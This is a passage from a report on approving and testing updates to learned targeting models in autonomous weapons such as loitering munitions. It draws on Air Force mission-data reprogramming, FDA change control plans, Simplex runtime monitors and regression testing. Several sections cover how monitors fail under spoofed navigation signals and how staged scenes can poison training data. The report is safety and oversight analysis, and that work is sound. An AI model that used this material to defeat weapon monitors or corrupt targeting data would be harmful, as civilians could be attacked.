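The result also depends on where the drone flies. If 200 of the 1,000 objects were valid targets, as they might be near an armoured column, the same rates at a threshold of 0.6 would give 180 correct attacks and 40 wrong ones, so only 18 per cent of the attacks would be wrong. A threshold that is tolerable at the front can be unacceptable on a supply road, so approvers should set the range of allowed thresholds together with the permitted area.

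Loose classification criteria contributed to a shootdown in March 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery on the Kuwait-Iraq border destroyed a British Tornado and killed both its crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the British board of inquiry considered the criteria "very broad" because they drew on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and thought they should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq.

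The British report named the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors alongside the criteria, according to FlightGlobal (2004). *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failure of the aircraft's identification transponder and concluded that the crew had followed procedures. The Patriot was applying criteria that people had programmed, not a trained model, but the board's complaint would apply to any autonomous weapon configured for every possible enemy instead of the one it faces.

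### How the US Air Force updates mission data

Electronic warfare is the best precedent for changing a weapon's data while leaving its main software alone. A military aircraft picks up enemy radar signals and compares them with a mission data file. DVIDS's *ACC command team gets inside look at Air Force’s EMSO wing* (2026) calls these files "complex digital libraries" that help aircraft identify and counter threats. Engineers maintain the mission data file separately from the operational flight program, the electronic-warfare system's main software.

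The procedure is set out in the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a 2021 manual with a recent supplement for one fighter wing:

1. Intelligence analysts or aircrews notice that a signal has changed, or that the equipment has responded badly to one.
2. Engineers at a reprogramming centre work out how the change affects the equipment. They may decide that new tactics are enough, or that nobody needs to do anything.
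3. If new data would help, the engineers prepare it and test it in a laboratory, using real equipment, a simulation or analysis. They also test it in flight if necessary.
4. The centre tells units what the new data does, and what will happen if they load it or leave it out.
5. The major command above the units, or an electronic-warfare cell, authorises the installation. This is permission and not an order, and a commander makes the final decision on which software to load.
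6. Each unit reports back within 72 hours of finishing the installation.

Most of this work now belongs to the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the Air Force set up in 2021 at Eglin in Florida. One of its groups supports dozens of systems for four US services and 44 partners, according to the wing's *350th Spectrum Warfare Group*.

The manual's time limits depend on urgency. In an emergency, the centre works around the clock and aims to release new data within 24 hours of confirming that a change is needed. For urgent changes, the goal is 72 hours. Routine changes wait for a scheduled update, which the 51st Fighter Wing in South Korea allows itself 120 days to load after the centre's message appears. According to Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, Josh Koslov, the former commander of the wing at Eglin, thought a war with China would require new data in under three hours. His successor, Larry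 Fenner, told DefenseScoop (2024) that he still wanted to reach three hours.

There is less evidence of how long updates actually take. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, Fenner would not give the current cycle time, but he said that updates had once come out only once or twice a year. According to a Navy release quoted in the same article, one squadron helped halve the production time for Marine Corps F-35 data. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) reports that the wing has also, in some cases, halved the time for reprogramming waveforms, the signals it develops for use against enemy systems.

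Updates can be slow even when data is separate from software. In 2017 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) expected the F-35's reprogramming laboratory to need 12 to 15 months to deliver a fully verified set of mission data for a new software version, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The aircraft's main software can take about as long. Of the three latest versions covered in DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, two each took 13 months from the first test flight to fielding, and the third had still not been fielded after more than 45 months. The 24-hour and 72-hour goals are realistic only for small changes to a file that engineers have already verified.

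Testing has also been weak. In 2017 the laboratory did not have enough signal generators to imitate the crowded radar environment of a real war. Three years later it still lacked adequate equipment, and the programme office had cut money for flight tests of new data, according to DOT&E. In an emergency, the manual lets units receive new mission data, but not new main software, before engineers have checked that it works with the equipment used to load and maintain it.

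The Air Force has tried to show these trade-offs to the people who bear the risk. Aronson's *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming* describes a "risk matrix" that one squadron tested at exercises in 2022 and 2023 to show commanders how much risk they accept by taking data sooner. A drone unit could use a similar matrix to show its commander, for example, that engineers had tested a new setting on tanks but not yet on civilian lorries.

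Under the manual, a change to mission data alone does not count as a modification, so it needs no modification proposal. A programme office might want the same treatment for an autonomous weapon's settings, but the Air Force's rule is about managing equipment and doesn't determine whether a change needs legal review. In the threshold example, the change from 0.9 to 0.6 deserves a review more than many retrained models would.

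### Where the comparison with a learned model fails

An engineer can read a mission data file. In a simplified example, one entry covers enemy radars transmitting between 9.0 and 9.2 gigahertz, and a civil radar transmits at 9.4. If a colleague proposes widening the entry to 9.5, the engineer can see that it would also cover the civil radar. The Air Force collects data on commercial and friendly transmitters so that its equipment can identify them correctly too.

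Nobody can tell from a threshold of 0.65 which civilian vehicles it would let in. To find out, engineers have to run the model on pictures of such vehicles, and the result holds only for vehicles like those in the pictures. Reference examples have to be tested the same way, because the numbers a real model uses to describe an image seldom have a meaning a person can check.

A mistake in a mission data file also tends to have a less direct effect. The aircraft may give the wrong warning or jam the wrong signal, but a pilot can still notice. The pilot might not catch the mistake, however, since the F-35 also uses mission data to tell friend from foe. An autonomous weapon may have nobody to question the result before it attacks.

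Even in electronic warfare, people may become too slow for some threats. Against the most advanced ones, equipment has to be reprogrammable within seconds to minutes, according to RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*. A library that people prepare, test and authorise would no longer be an adequate model for those threats, although RAND still sees a role for the existing process as the Air Force moves towards what it calls a "cognitive future".

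### Too many combinations to test one by one

Suppose a drone has five adjustable settings: its search area, time limit, threshold, target list and set of normalisation statistics. If each setting has ten permitted values, the drone has 100,000 possible configurations. Testing each configuration in flight for one hour would take more than 11 years of continuous flying.

Engineers can do much of the work without flying the drone. Of these five settings, only the normalisation statistics change the model's scores, so they can run the model ten times on a large set of recorded images, once with each set of statistics, and save the scores. A simple program can then calculate what the drone would have reported under each of the 10,000 combinations of the other four settings (area, time, threshold and target list).

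This doesn't fully replace flight tests, because the drone's route can depend on what it finds. It also covers only the objects in the recordings. But it can show which combinations produce the most false alarms, so the test team knows which ones to fly.

Combinations cause problems even when engineers have tested the parts. In 2020 DOT&E reported that the F-35 programme tested new flight software and then bundled it with mission data and other products that were not ready in time for those tests. The final package received little or no testing before it reached units, which then found significant problems. An approver can avoid some of this by offering a few complete profiles instead of five separately adjustable parameters. If crews can choose only among eight profiles, such as "open country, snow, tanks only", the team can test all eight.

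### Which settings to expose, and to whom

Approvers should let the crew adjust a setting only if the crew has a reason to change it and the team has tested its whole range. For a loitering munition, the adjustable settings would usually be the search area, the time limit, a narrow range of thresholds and a choice among tested target lists. Normalisation statistics should come only in tested sets. Reference examples should come from the central team, which can check each new one against pictures of civilian objects before sending it out.

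Some settings can be one-way, so the crew can make the weapon more restrictive than the tested baseline but never less. With a baseline threshold of 0.70, the crew could choose 0.80 but not 0.60. Any object that scores at least 0.80 also scores at least 0.70, so raising the threshold cannot add anything to what the drone may attack. Shrinking the area, shortening the search or removing a target works the same way. If the crew can make only changes like these, no combination of them allows an attack on an object that the baseline would have ruled out. The team can then concentrate on finding errors at the baseline.

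Designers have to ensure that removing a class from the target list doesn't change how the software labels objects. Suppose a model scores an object at 0.80 as a lorry and 0.72 as a tank, and the software keeps the label with the higher score. If a crew removes lorries from the target list, the drone should ignore the object. But if the software removes "lorry" from the possible labels instead, it labels the object a tank, and the drone attacks it.

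A one-way setting can also change which object a munition hits. Suppose a munition meets a tank that the model scores at 0.72, and later a lorry that it wrongly scores at 0.85. With a threshold of 0.70, the munition hits the tank and is destroyed. With a stricter threshold of 0.80, it passes the tank and attacks the lorry. The team could have found the scoring error at the baseline setting, but the stricter setting led to the attack.

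Raising the threshold for firing does not always make a weapon safer. If a ship's missile defence system has too high a threshold, it may let a missile through. Approvers of such a system need to set both a minimum and a maximum threshold.

Any change that makes a weapon less restrictive should require two people, while one person should be enough to tighten a setting. The Air Force already divides this kind of work among engineers who prepare mission data, a command that authorises it and a commander who decides whether to load it. The second person needs evidence to check before approving a change. In the threshold example, the software could show that the weapon would attack 49 of the 980 other objects in the test set at the new setting, instead of 2. Requiring a second person won't prevent a bad setting if both people rely on the same bad intelligence.

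Looser settings should also expire. A crew that lowers a threshold for one mission may forget to raise it again, or hand the drone over to a crew that doesn't know about the change. The weapon could return to its baseline after each landing, or after a fixed number of launches if it has no clock the force can trust. It should not switch back during an engagement, when the operators expect it to behave as they set it. Until a force documents using expiry dates and one-way settings on a learned targeting model, approvers should treat both as design ideas and test them like any other part of the weapon.

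These controls help little if an enemy gets into the computers where engineers prepare the settings, because a signed file from one of those computers would pass every check on the weapon. DOT&E's 2024 *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* report notes that testers had begun trying to break into the laboratory that supplies the aircraft's mission data. An approver should ask for the same kind of test of any office that prepares settings for an autonomous weapon.

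### When no setting will help

Critics of the scheme object that changing the settings cannot make a model recognise something it has no way to represent. Suppose the enemy hides tanks inside wooden shells that look like farm trailers. The toy model might give both a hidden tank and a real trailer marks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The picture may contain a clue, such as deep ruts behind the tank, but the model has no mark for ruts. The two objects would therefore get the same result under any threshold, target list or set of reference examples.

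The objection is correct for this kind of disguise, but many disguises leave some differences that the model already represents. The tank with tyres and the lorry have nearly the same score, yet the tank's mark for tracks is 0.5 and the lorry's is 0.0. The approved weights gave that difference too little influence, but the model could still use it with the help of a reference example.

Engineers can find out which case they face before retraining the model. For the zebra-striped trucks, they would run the frozen model on pictures of striped military trucks and of civilian lorries, then check whether the model's internal numbers separate the two groups. If they do, the team may be able to send out a tested reference example within hours. If the groups overlap, adjusting the settings to miss fewer military trucks will lead to more attacks on civilian lorries.

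The Air Force's process has a similar limit. When new mission data cannot solve a problem, the reprogramming centre asks for a change to the main software or the hardware. For a recognition model, the equivalent is new weights, whether in a complete model or an adapter. Until the team has tested the new weights, the weapon should not attack objects of that kind unless a person has identified the target.

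## Approving a range of changes in advance

When no setting can make an old model recognise the enemy's latest disguise, the force needs new weights, and it will need them again when the disguise changes. Officials and lawyers could examine each new version from the beginning. They could also decide once which changes they would accept, and let engineers release any version that stays within those limits. Such a set of limits is a bounded adaptation envelope. For a weapon, it has to settle:

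- what may change, such as the model's weights but not the target list;
- which data the engineers may use;
- how they make the change, and whether the weapon may ever make it alone;
- how far a changed version may depart from the approved one;
- which tests each changed version has to pass;
- what ends the permission, such as a date or an attack on a civilian vehicle.

Leaving out one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, an envelope with strict tests but no rule about data would let engineers train the model on scenes that an enemy had staged. In the United States, an envelope exempts a weapon from new senior reviews only if the original approval covers the envelope.

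### Limits on weights, behaviour and actions

The hardest part of an advance approval to write is how far a changed version may depart from the approved one. Approvers can limit how much the weights change, set requirements for the changed model's test performance, or restrict what the weapon may do regardless of the model's output.

Limits on weights are the easiest to check, because a program can compare two files and add up the differences without any test images. But the total is of little help in predicting what the weapon will attack. In the toy model, version A raised the barrel's weight by 0.30 and lowered the outline's by 0.30, a total movement of 0.60. Version B changed the three weights by 0.25, 0.30 and 0.05, also a total of 0.60. A limit on total movement would accept both versions or reject both, although only A misclassifies the first lorry as a tank.

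In a model this simple, a very tight limit on weight changes does give a guarantee. The approved version scores the lorry with the longer pipe at 0.595. If no weight may move by more than 0.077, that score can never exceed 0.699, which is below the threshold of 0.70. But the tank with tyres starts at 0.56 and can never score more than 0.676, so retraining within the limit would never enable the model to detect it. In a real model, with millions of weights in many layers, engineers would struggle even to calculate such a guarantee. A limit on weight changes is still useful as an alarm, and for timing the legal reviews of a weapon that learns on its own.

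Limits on measured behaviour are closer to what approvers care about. Engineers test both the approved version and the changed one on the same images, and the envelope specifies which results are acceptable. But the results hold only for objects like those in the images, as the lorry with the longer pipe showed for version B.

Limits on actions apply whatever the model outputs. If a separate component prevents a drone from attacking anything outside its search area, that limit still applies after any change to the model's weights, but it does not protect a civilian lorry inside the area.

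| What the envelope limits | Example | How to check it | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Total movement of no more than 0.60 | Compare two files | Version A, which attacks the lorry |
| Measured behaviour | No civilian vehicle in the test images counts as a tank | Run the model on the images | A vehicle unlike any in the images |
| Actions | No attack outside the search area | Put a monitor on the weapon | An attack on a lorry inside the area |

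An envelope for a weapon needs limits on both behaviour and actions, because each leaves a gap that the other partly fills.

### Small losses add up

A limit on behaviour also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose that the approved version finds 900 of the 1,000 tanks in a test set, and the envelope allows each update to lose up to 1 per cent of the previous version's accuracy. The first update could then find 891 tanks and the second about 882, and both would be acceptable. After twenty updates that each lose 1 per cent, the model would find only about 736 tanks, or 82 per cent of the original 900, although every update passed.

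Comparing each update with the approved version prevents this. If every update must find at least 98 per cent as many tanks as the approved version, the lowest acceptable number is 882. The second update just passes, and the third, which finds 873, fails.

Mistakes about civilians can add up in the same way. If each update is allowed to increase the number of civilian vehicles that the model misclassifies as tanks by one, the model could misclassify twenty more after twenty updates.

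Engineers should still compare each update with the one before it. Suppose the fifth update finds 950 tanks and the sixth finds 890. The sixth is within the limit, but something went wrong between the two, and the team should find out what before releasing the sixth. The approved version should remain the reference until the approvers examine and approve a later version individually.

### How medical regulators approve changes in advance

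The most developed precedent comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them, and a manufacturer must normally return for another review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement works poorly for software that improves with each new batch of scans. In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper proposing that manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan in their first application, describing future changes.

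Congress explicitly authorised these plans in December 2022, although the FDA had already been accepting them for some time, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. Under the law, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The details of what a plan should contain are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). In August 2025 the FDA reissued this guidance, which still asks for three parts:

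1. A description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will receive the same change.
2. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
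3. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The guidance is only advice, but a manufacturer has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. If the manufacturer changes a device in some other way and sells it, the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

Much of the FDA's advice on medical devices would also suit weapons. It recommends that a plan cover a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. Engineers should compare a new version with both the original device and the last modified one, using test data kept separate from the model's development. If a version fails for a reason connected with the plan, they should record the failure and not release that version. Manufacturers should also tell users what has changed, much as a force would brief its crews.

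The FDA is more cautious about software that changes itself. It will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them, but it does not specify what those should be. It advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with its staff before applying.

One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies the software detects stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must submit a new application before claiming this ability, because the plan had no tests for it. Similarly, if a model retrained on disguised tanks also learned to recognise rocket launchers, an envelope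 written for tanks would not allow the weapon to attack launchers.

American law also protects against drift from one product to the next. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. They can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

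The maker of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs without an invasive procedure, has used its plan to update the device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original device's targets for the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies and the share without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also checked that the update was not significantly worse than the prior version for particular groups of patients. For a first update, the prior version may well be the original, but if they repeated the same check over many updates, small losses for one group could add up, as in the tank example.

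Most medical devices that use machine learning are still authorised without a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 of them, or 16.7 per cent. Just over half of the 28 were in radiology. The count shows how many manufacturers wanted the option of changing a device, but not how often they used it or how well the changed devices worked.

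Other regulators are adopting the idea. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) finalised its own principles in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). They cover all kinds of software and assume that a device keeps its original intended use as it changes, as Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) explains. For a weapon, the closest equivalent to intended use is its approved mission and target list.

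### European rules for changes and for aircraft

The EU AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. If the provider determined a change in advance and documented it for the first assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification and does not require a new assessment. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so this rule does not bind European armed forces or allow them to skip a legal review, though they may borrow it.

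Aviation regulators have moved more slowly on learning in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far written its guidance for models that stop learning before approval. Its first regulatory proposal on AI aims to match the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA (2026) then took comments until 12 August on a new concept paper that adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and operations where the human user may be absent. Neither addition implies learning in flight, since engineers can train a model in a simulator and freeze it before flight.

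### What does not carry over to a weapon

Unlike a lung disease, an enemy changes its appearance when a model has learned to recognise it, and may do so within days of noticing that an update works. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep data relevant over time and how they will stop anyone from maliciously adding or deleting training data. Those questions apply to weapons too, but the FDA assumes that an attacker has to break into a database. An enemy can corrupt a weapon's training data by parking painted lorries where drones will film them. Advance approval for a weapon's updates therefore needs to expire much sooner than a medical plan, and each update needs to be tested on fresh images.

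Hospitals also learn more about their software's mistakes than armed forces do, because a later scan or the course of the disease may reveal them. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor harm to patients as they update a device. A force seldom gets such reliable reports about a loitering munition, so approvers have to rely more on tests before release and should allow smaller changes.

Secrecy also removes the check of public scrutiny. The FDA recommends that public summaries of a device describe its planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements. This openness allowed outside researchers to count the plans. A force cannot publish an envelope so freely, because an enemy who knew its limits could design a disguise just beyond them. A security-cleared inspector from outside the programme that wanted the update could partly replace public scrutiny. The FDA is independent of the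 manufacturers it regulates, whereas a US service is the first judge of changes to its own weapons.

### How a runtime monitor enforces limits

Even with good tests, a changed model can do something dangerous in a situation they did not cover. A design known as Simplex uses a runtime monitor to prevent some kinds of danger during use. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. Its purpose was close to that of an adaptation envelope.

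A Simplex system has two controllers and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine. One controller performs well but comes with no guarantee. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that this controller may be complex and adaptive. The other is a simple fallback that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller can propose any action but the monitor determines whether the machine takes it.

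Suppose that a loitering munition flies at 40 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area, and that its fallback is a hard turn away from the edge. The turn takes 150 metres. The monitor adds 10 metres in case the munition's position is slightly wrong, so it must always keep 160 metres in hand. Every half-second, it goes through the following steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, in this case to fly straight on.
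2. The monitor calculates where the munition would be half a second later, which is 20 metres closer to the edge.
3. It checks whether at least 160 metres would remain.
4. If so, the munition carries out the proposal. At 200 metres from the edge, flying on would leave 180, and at 180 it would leave 160, so the monitor allows both.
5. If not, the fallback takes over. At 160 metres, flying on would leave only 140, so the munition turns away.

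The munition turns in time whatever the learned controller's weights are, so engineers can retrain that controller without proving again that it respects the boundary, as long as the munition still flies as the monitor's calculation assumes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as one school of thought on certification, in which most of the burden of proof falls on the fallback, the monitor and the switch. All three therefore have to stay frozen and outside the envelope, each with its own digest.

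The guarantee still depends on the monitor having accurate information. If an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals, the monitor can let a munition cross the edge while calculating that it is well inside. A strong wind or a damaged wing could also make the turn longer than 150 metres.

Some fallbacks are too complicated to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Before each action, the system works out a backup plan and confirms that it would be safe. If it cannot find a safe plan, it rejects the action and follows the last plan that passed. In the paper's case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

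Simplex can also accommodate learning during use. In the traditional design, once the fallback has taken over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) instead retrains the learned controller while the system operates and later returns control to it. Its case studies were a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas. In both, software can calculate the danger from measurements such as the distance to an obstacle or the level of sugar in the blood. The method is therefore a better precedent for a drone that learns to fly than for one that learns to recognise tanks.

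A weapon also needs a safe fallback. A loitering munition could break off the attack and climb away, but holding fire is not a safe fallback for a ship's missile defence system.

### The X-62A flights

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has used a real fighter to test piloting software trained with machine learning. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, starting with a 2020 contest in which the best software agent beat an expert human pilot in simulated dogfights. Developers later loaded an agent onto the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and it flew several sorties against simulated opponents.

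DARPA announced in April 2024 that its teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software on the X-62A aircraft over 21 test flights beginning in December 2022. In September 2023, the AI flew the aircraft in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but did not need to during the dogfights. The developers made their changes between flights, so the programme is a precedent for frequent central updates rather than for a weapon that learns in the air.

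*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the risks of a planned flight test in which a neural network would control an aircraft near another one. The team would plan every scenario and run it in simulation before the flight, and would tell a ground station about each phase of the flight. A runtime monitor would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot could step in if it failed. A loitering munition has no safety pilot, so if its monitor fails, only a remote operator with a working link can step in.

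There is good evidence that a monitor can work on the X-62A, though no single test covers a monitor overseeing a learned controller in real flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights with a monitor that blends a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The monitor completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related monitor to a learned controller and kept the aircraft within its boundaries and clear of collisions, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

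The flights are also weak evidence about targeting. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The agents had to outmanoeuvre another aircraft, not decide whether an object under a pile of tyres was a tank. A later DARPA project, AI Reinforcements, is intended to handle incomplete information and conditions that change after training.

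### Why a monitor cannot recognise a lawful target

A monitor can enforce limits on area or speed because those limits are numerical and the weapon has instruments that measure its position and speed without using the recognition model. No instrument measures whether an object is a lawful target. To check that an object is a tank, the monitor would need its own recognition model, which the enemy's disguise could also fool. If engineers had a model reliable enough to overrule the first one, the force should use that model to choose the targets.

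Even a perfect tank detector could not determine whether an attack is lawful. The tank's crew may be surrendering, or so many civilians may be sheltering beside it that the attack would be unlawful. A commander has to judge those facts, often from information that is not in the image.

Designers can still use simple measurements to prevent some of the worst mistakes. A T-72 tank is about 3.6 metres wide, while most lorries are about 2.5. A munition with a laser rangefinder could estimate an object's width and abort the attack if it is less than 3 metres. That would stop version A from attacking either of the lorries with pipes. It would not protect a combine harvester, which can be as wide as a tank, and an enemy might learn to make a tank look narrower. A monitor can also block an attack that lacks a signed confirmation from an operator, although it can't verify the operator's judgement.

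### A draft envelope for the tyre scenario

No armed force appears to have published an adaptation envelope for an autonomous weapon, so this draft is an illustration with invented figures. It applies to the loitering munition that runs the toy model.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Weapon | The munition searches open country for enemy tanks and may attack nothing else. The record identifies the approved version by its digest. |
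| What may change | Only the recognition model's weights may change. The threshold of 0.70, the target list, the other code and the monitor stay as approved. |
| Data | Engineers use the original training images, new images of tanks under tyres, nets or similar materials, and images of civilian vehicles from the same area. Two people check each new label. Test images stay out of training. |
| Method | A central team retrains the model, starting from the approved weights each time. No munition changes its own weights. |
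| Limits on behaviour | A new version finds at least 98 per cent as many bare tanks as the approved version. No civilian vehicle in the test images scores above 0.65. |
| Limits on actions | The monitor keeps the munition within its search area and time limit and blocks attacks on anything narrower than 3 metres. |
| Tests | Engineers run the approved version, the last released version and the new one on the same images. They record every failure and release no version that fails. |
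| Decision | The head of the test team and a theatre lawyer both sign each release. |
| End of permission | The permission lapses after 60 days or ten updates. It ends at once if a munition attacks a civilian object, if the force fits a different camera, or if the enemy begins to disguise tanks as civilian vehicles. From then on, a person confirms every target. |

The limit of 0.65 for civilian vehicles leaves a margin below the threshold, because the test images cannot include every lorry. The next table applies this limit to versions A and B and to a third retrained version, C.

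| Version | Weights (barrel, outline, tracks) | Bare tank | Tank with tyres | Lorry with pipe | Lorry with longer pipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.00, 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | Rejected |
| B | 0.75, 0.00, 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.675 | 0.7125 | Rejected |
| C | 0.67, 0.00, 0.33 | 0.867 | 0.701 | 0.603 | 0.6365 | Released |

With this margin, the team would reject version B even if its test images included only the first lorry. Version C relies more on the tracks, which lorries don't have. The weights of all three versions have moved by a total of 0.60 from the approved version, so no limit on total movement could have distinguished C from A and B.

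Version C finds the tank with tyres by a margin of only 0.001, so a few more tyres would hide the tank again. Approvers could give the engineers more room by allowing civilian vehicles to score up to 0.68, but the munition would then be more likely to attack a lorry that the tests had missed. They should make that choice when they write the envelope, before a unit that is losing tanks asks for an exception.

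The draft can save time only if the force prepares for it. The civilian images, the testing software and the two people who sign have to be in place before the enemy starts disguising its tanks. The team then has to collect and label pictures of the disguised tanks, retrain the model and run the tests. It might manage this within a day if drones were already filming the tanks from several angles. If it had only a handful of pictures, they would still be too few even with the envelope, and a person would have to confirm each target in the meantime. The number of test images needed depends on how rare a mistake the approvers need to rule out.

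A programme office may ask for broader terms, such as permission to retrain against "any visual disguise". That would avoid a new decision each time the enemy tried a different disguise, but the approvers would be accepting changes that nobody had designed a test for. The FDA's preference for a few specific changes is the better model. The draft covers materials that hide a tank's outline, because finding more of these tanks need not endanger anyone else. It leaves out wooden shells that imitate farm trailers, because a weapon retrained to recognise them might attack real trailers. The approvers should decide separately whether the force may retrain for those shells at all.

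## Testing an updated version before use

An adaptation envelope is only as good as the tests each new version must pass. Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 requires testing of any change made after a weapon's first full round of operational tests, but leaves much of the method to test officials. Many of their rules are in Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, as most recognition models do, and excludes reinforcement learning until test methods for it mature.

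The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, because testers can't reliably predict a model's behavior between test cases. Engineers who know how far a shell flies at two gun angles can use physics to work out its range at the angles in between, but no comparable theory predicts what a trained model will do with a picture that falls between two test pictures. The guidebook also calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past", because forces will keep retraining their models. A test team therefore has to choose which tests to run on each update, and needs to know how much each one can prove.

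### Stating the change and rerunning the old tests

The engineers should first write down what they changed and why. In the tyre scenario, they might write that they replaced the recognition model's weights because the old version missed 24 of 30 tanks covered in tyres. From the reason, the testers can identify a new condition to test, and the list of changes helps them decide how much else to retest. They can check the list by comparing digests file by file. If only the weights should have changed but the target list also has a new digest, testing should stop until someone explains the difference.

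The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends code isolation, in which developers separate safety-critical software from the rest so that a change to a non-critical part needs only limited tests. A new layout for the operator's map might qualify for limited testing, but new weights for a recognition model would not, because they affect what the weapon attacks.

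Under Manual 5000.101, test plans must specify when, how and how often engineers train a model, and which regression tests follow. The manual also warns that training a model several times on the same data can produce several different models. The team therefore has to test the finished model, even if the data and training method have been approved.

For the regression test, the team runs the old and new versions on the same images. These should include ordinary tanks, to check that the new version still recognises them. They should also include every object that an earlier version got wrong, such as the lorry with the longer pipe. The team should score rare but important objects separately, because a model that misclassifies every ambulance can still score 99 per cent on a test set of 990 common vehicles and 10 ambulances.

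Differential testing, one of the methods named in the manual, lets testers compare the old and new versions without labeling every image. They run both versions on the same inputs and treat disagreements as signs of a fault. If drones send back 100,000 new images and the versions disagree on 400 of them, people can start by labeling those 400. The method is quick, but it can't find a mistake that both versions make.

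### When a better average hides new mistakes

Suppose the old version is right on 95 per cent of 1,000 test images and the new one on 96 per cent. The results might break down like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 920 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

The new version corrects 40 mistakes and makes 30 new ones, so it misclassifies 3 per cent of all the images after the old version classified them correctly. If the 40 are tanks with tyres and the 30 are civilian lorries that the model now classifies as tanks, the force should reject the update. An approver who saw only the two versions' average scores would probably accept it.

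In 2021 Sijie Yan and colleagues named these reversals "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training*, a study of image classifiers. They reduced the flips by giving more weight during training to examples the old model had classified correctly.

Accuracy can mislead even when testers are judging only one version. The AI guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be useless despite being right 99.99999 per cent of the time. It helps to measure precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the model reports) as well. But both are averages, so neither changes if a new version stops attacking five lorries and starts attacking five buses. Testers also need a list of the individual cases in which the new version reverses the old one's decision, with a picture of each.

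A rule that allowed no reversals would block almost every update, because retraining alone can change how the system classifies a borderline image. For the loitering munition, approvers could allow the new version to miss a few tanks that the old one found, but not to report as a target any civilian object that the old one did not.

### How many trials the new condition needs

The team then tests the updated version on the condition that prompted the update and on civilian objects that resemble it. They need more trials to rule out rarer mistakes.

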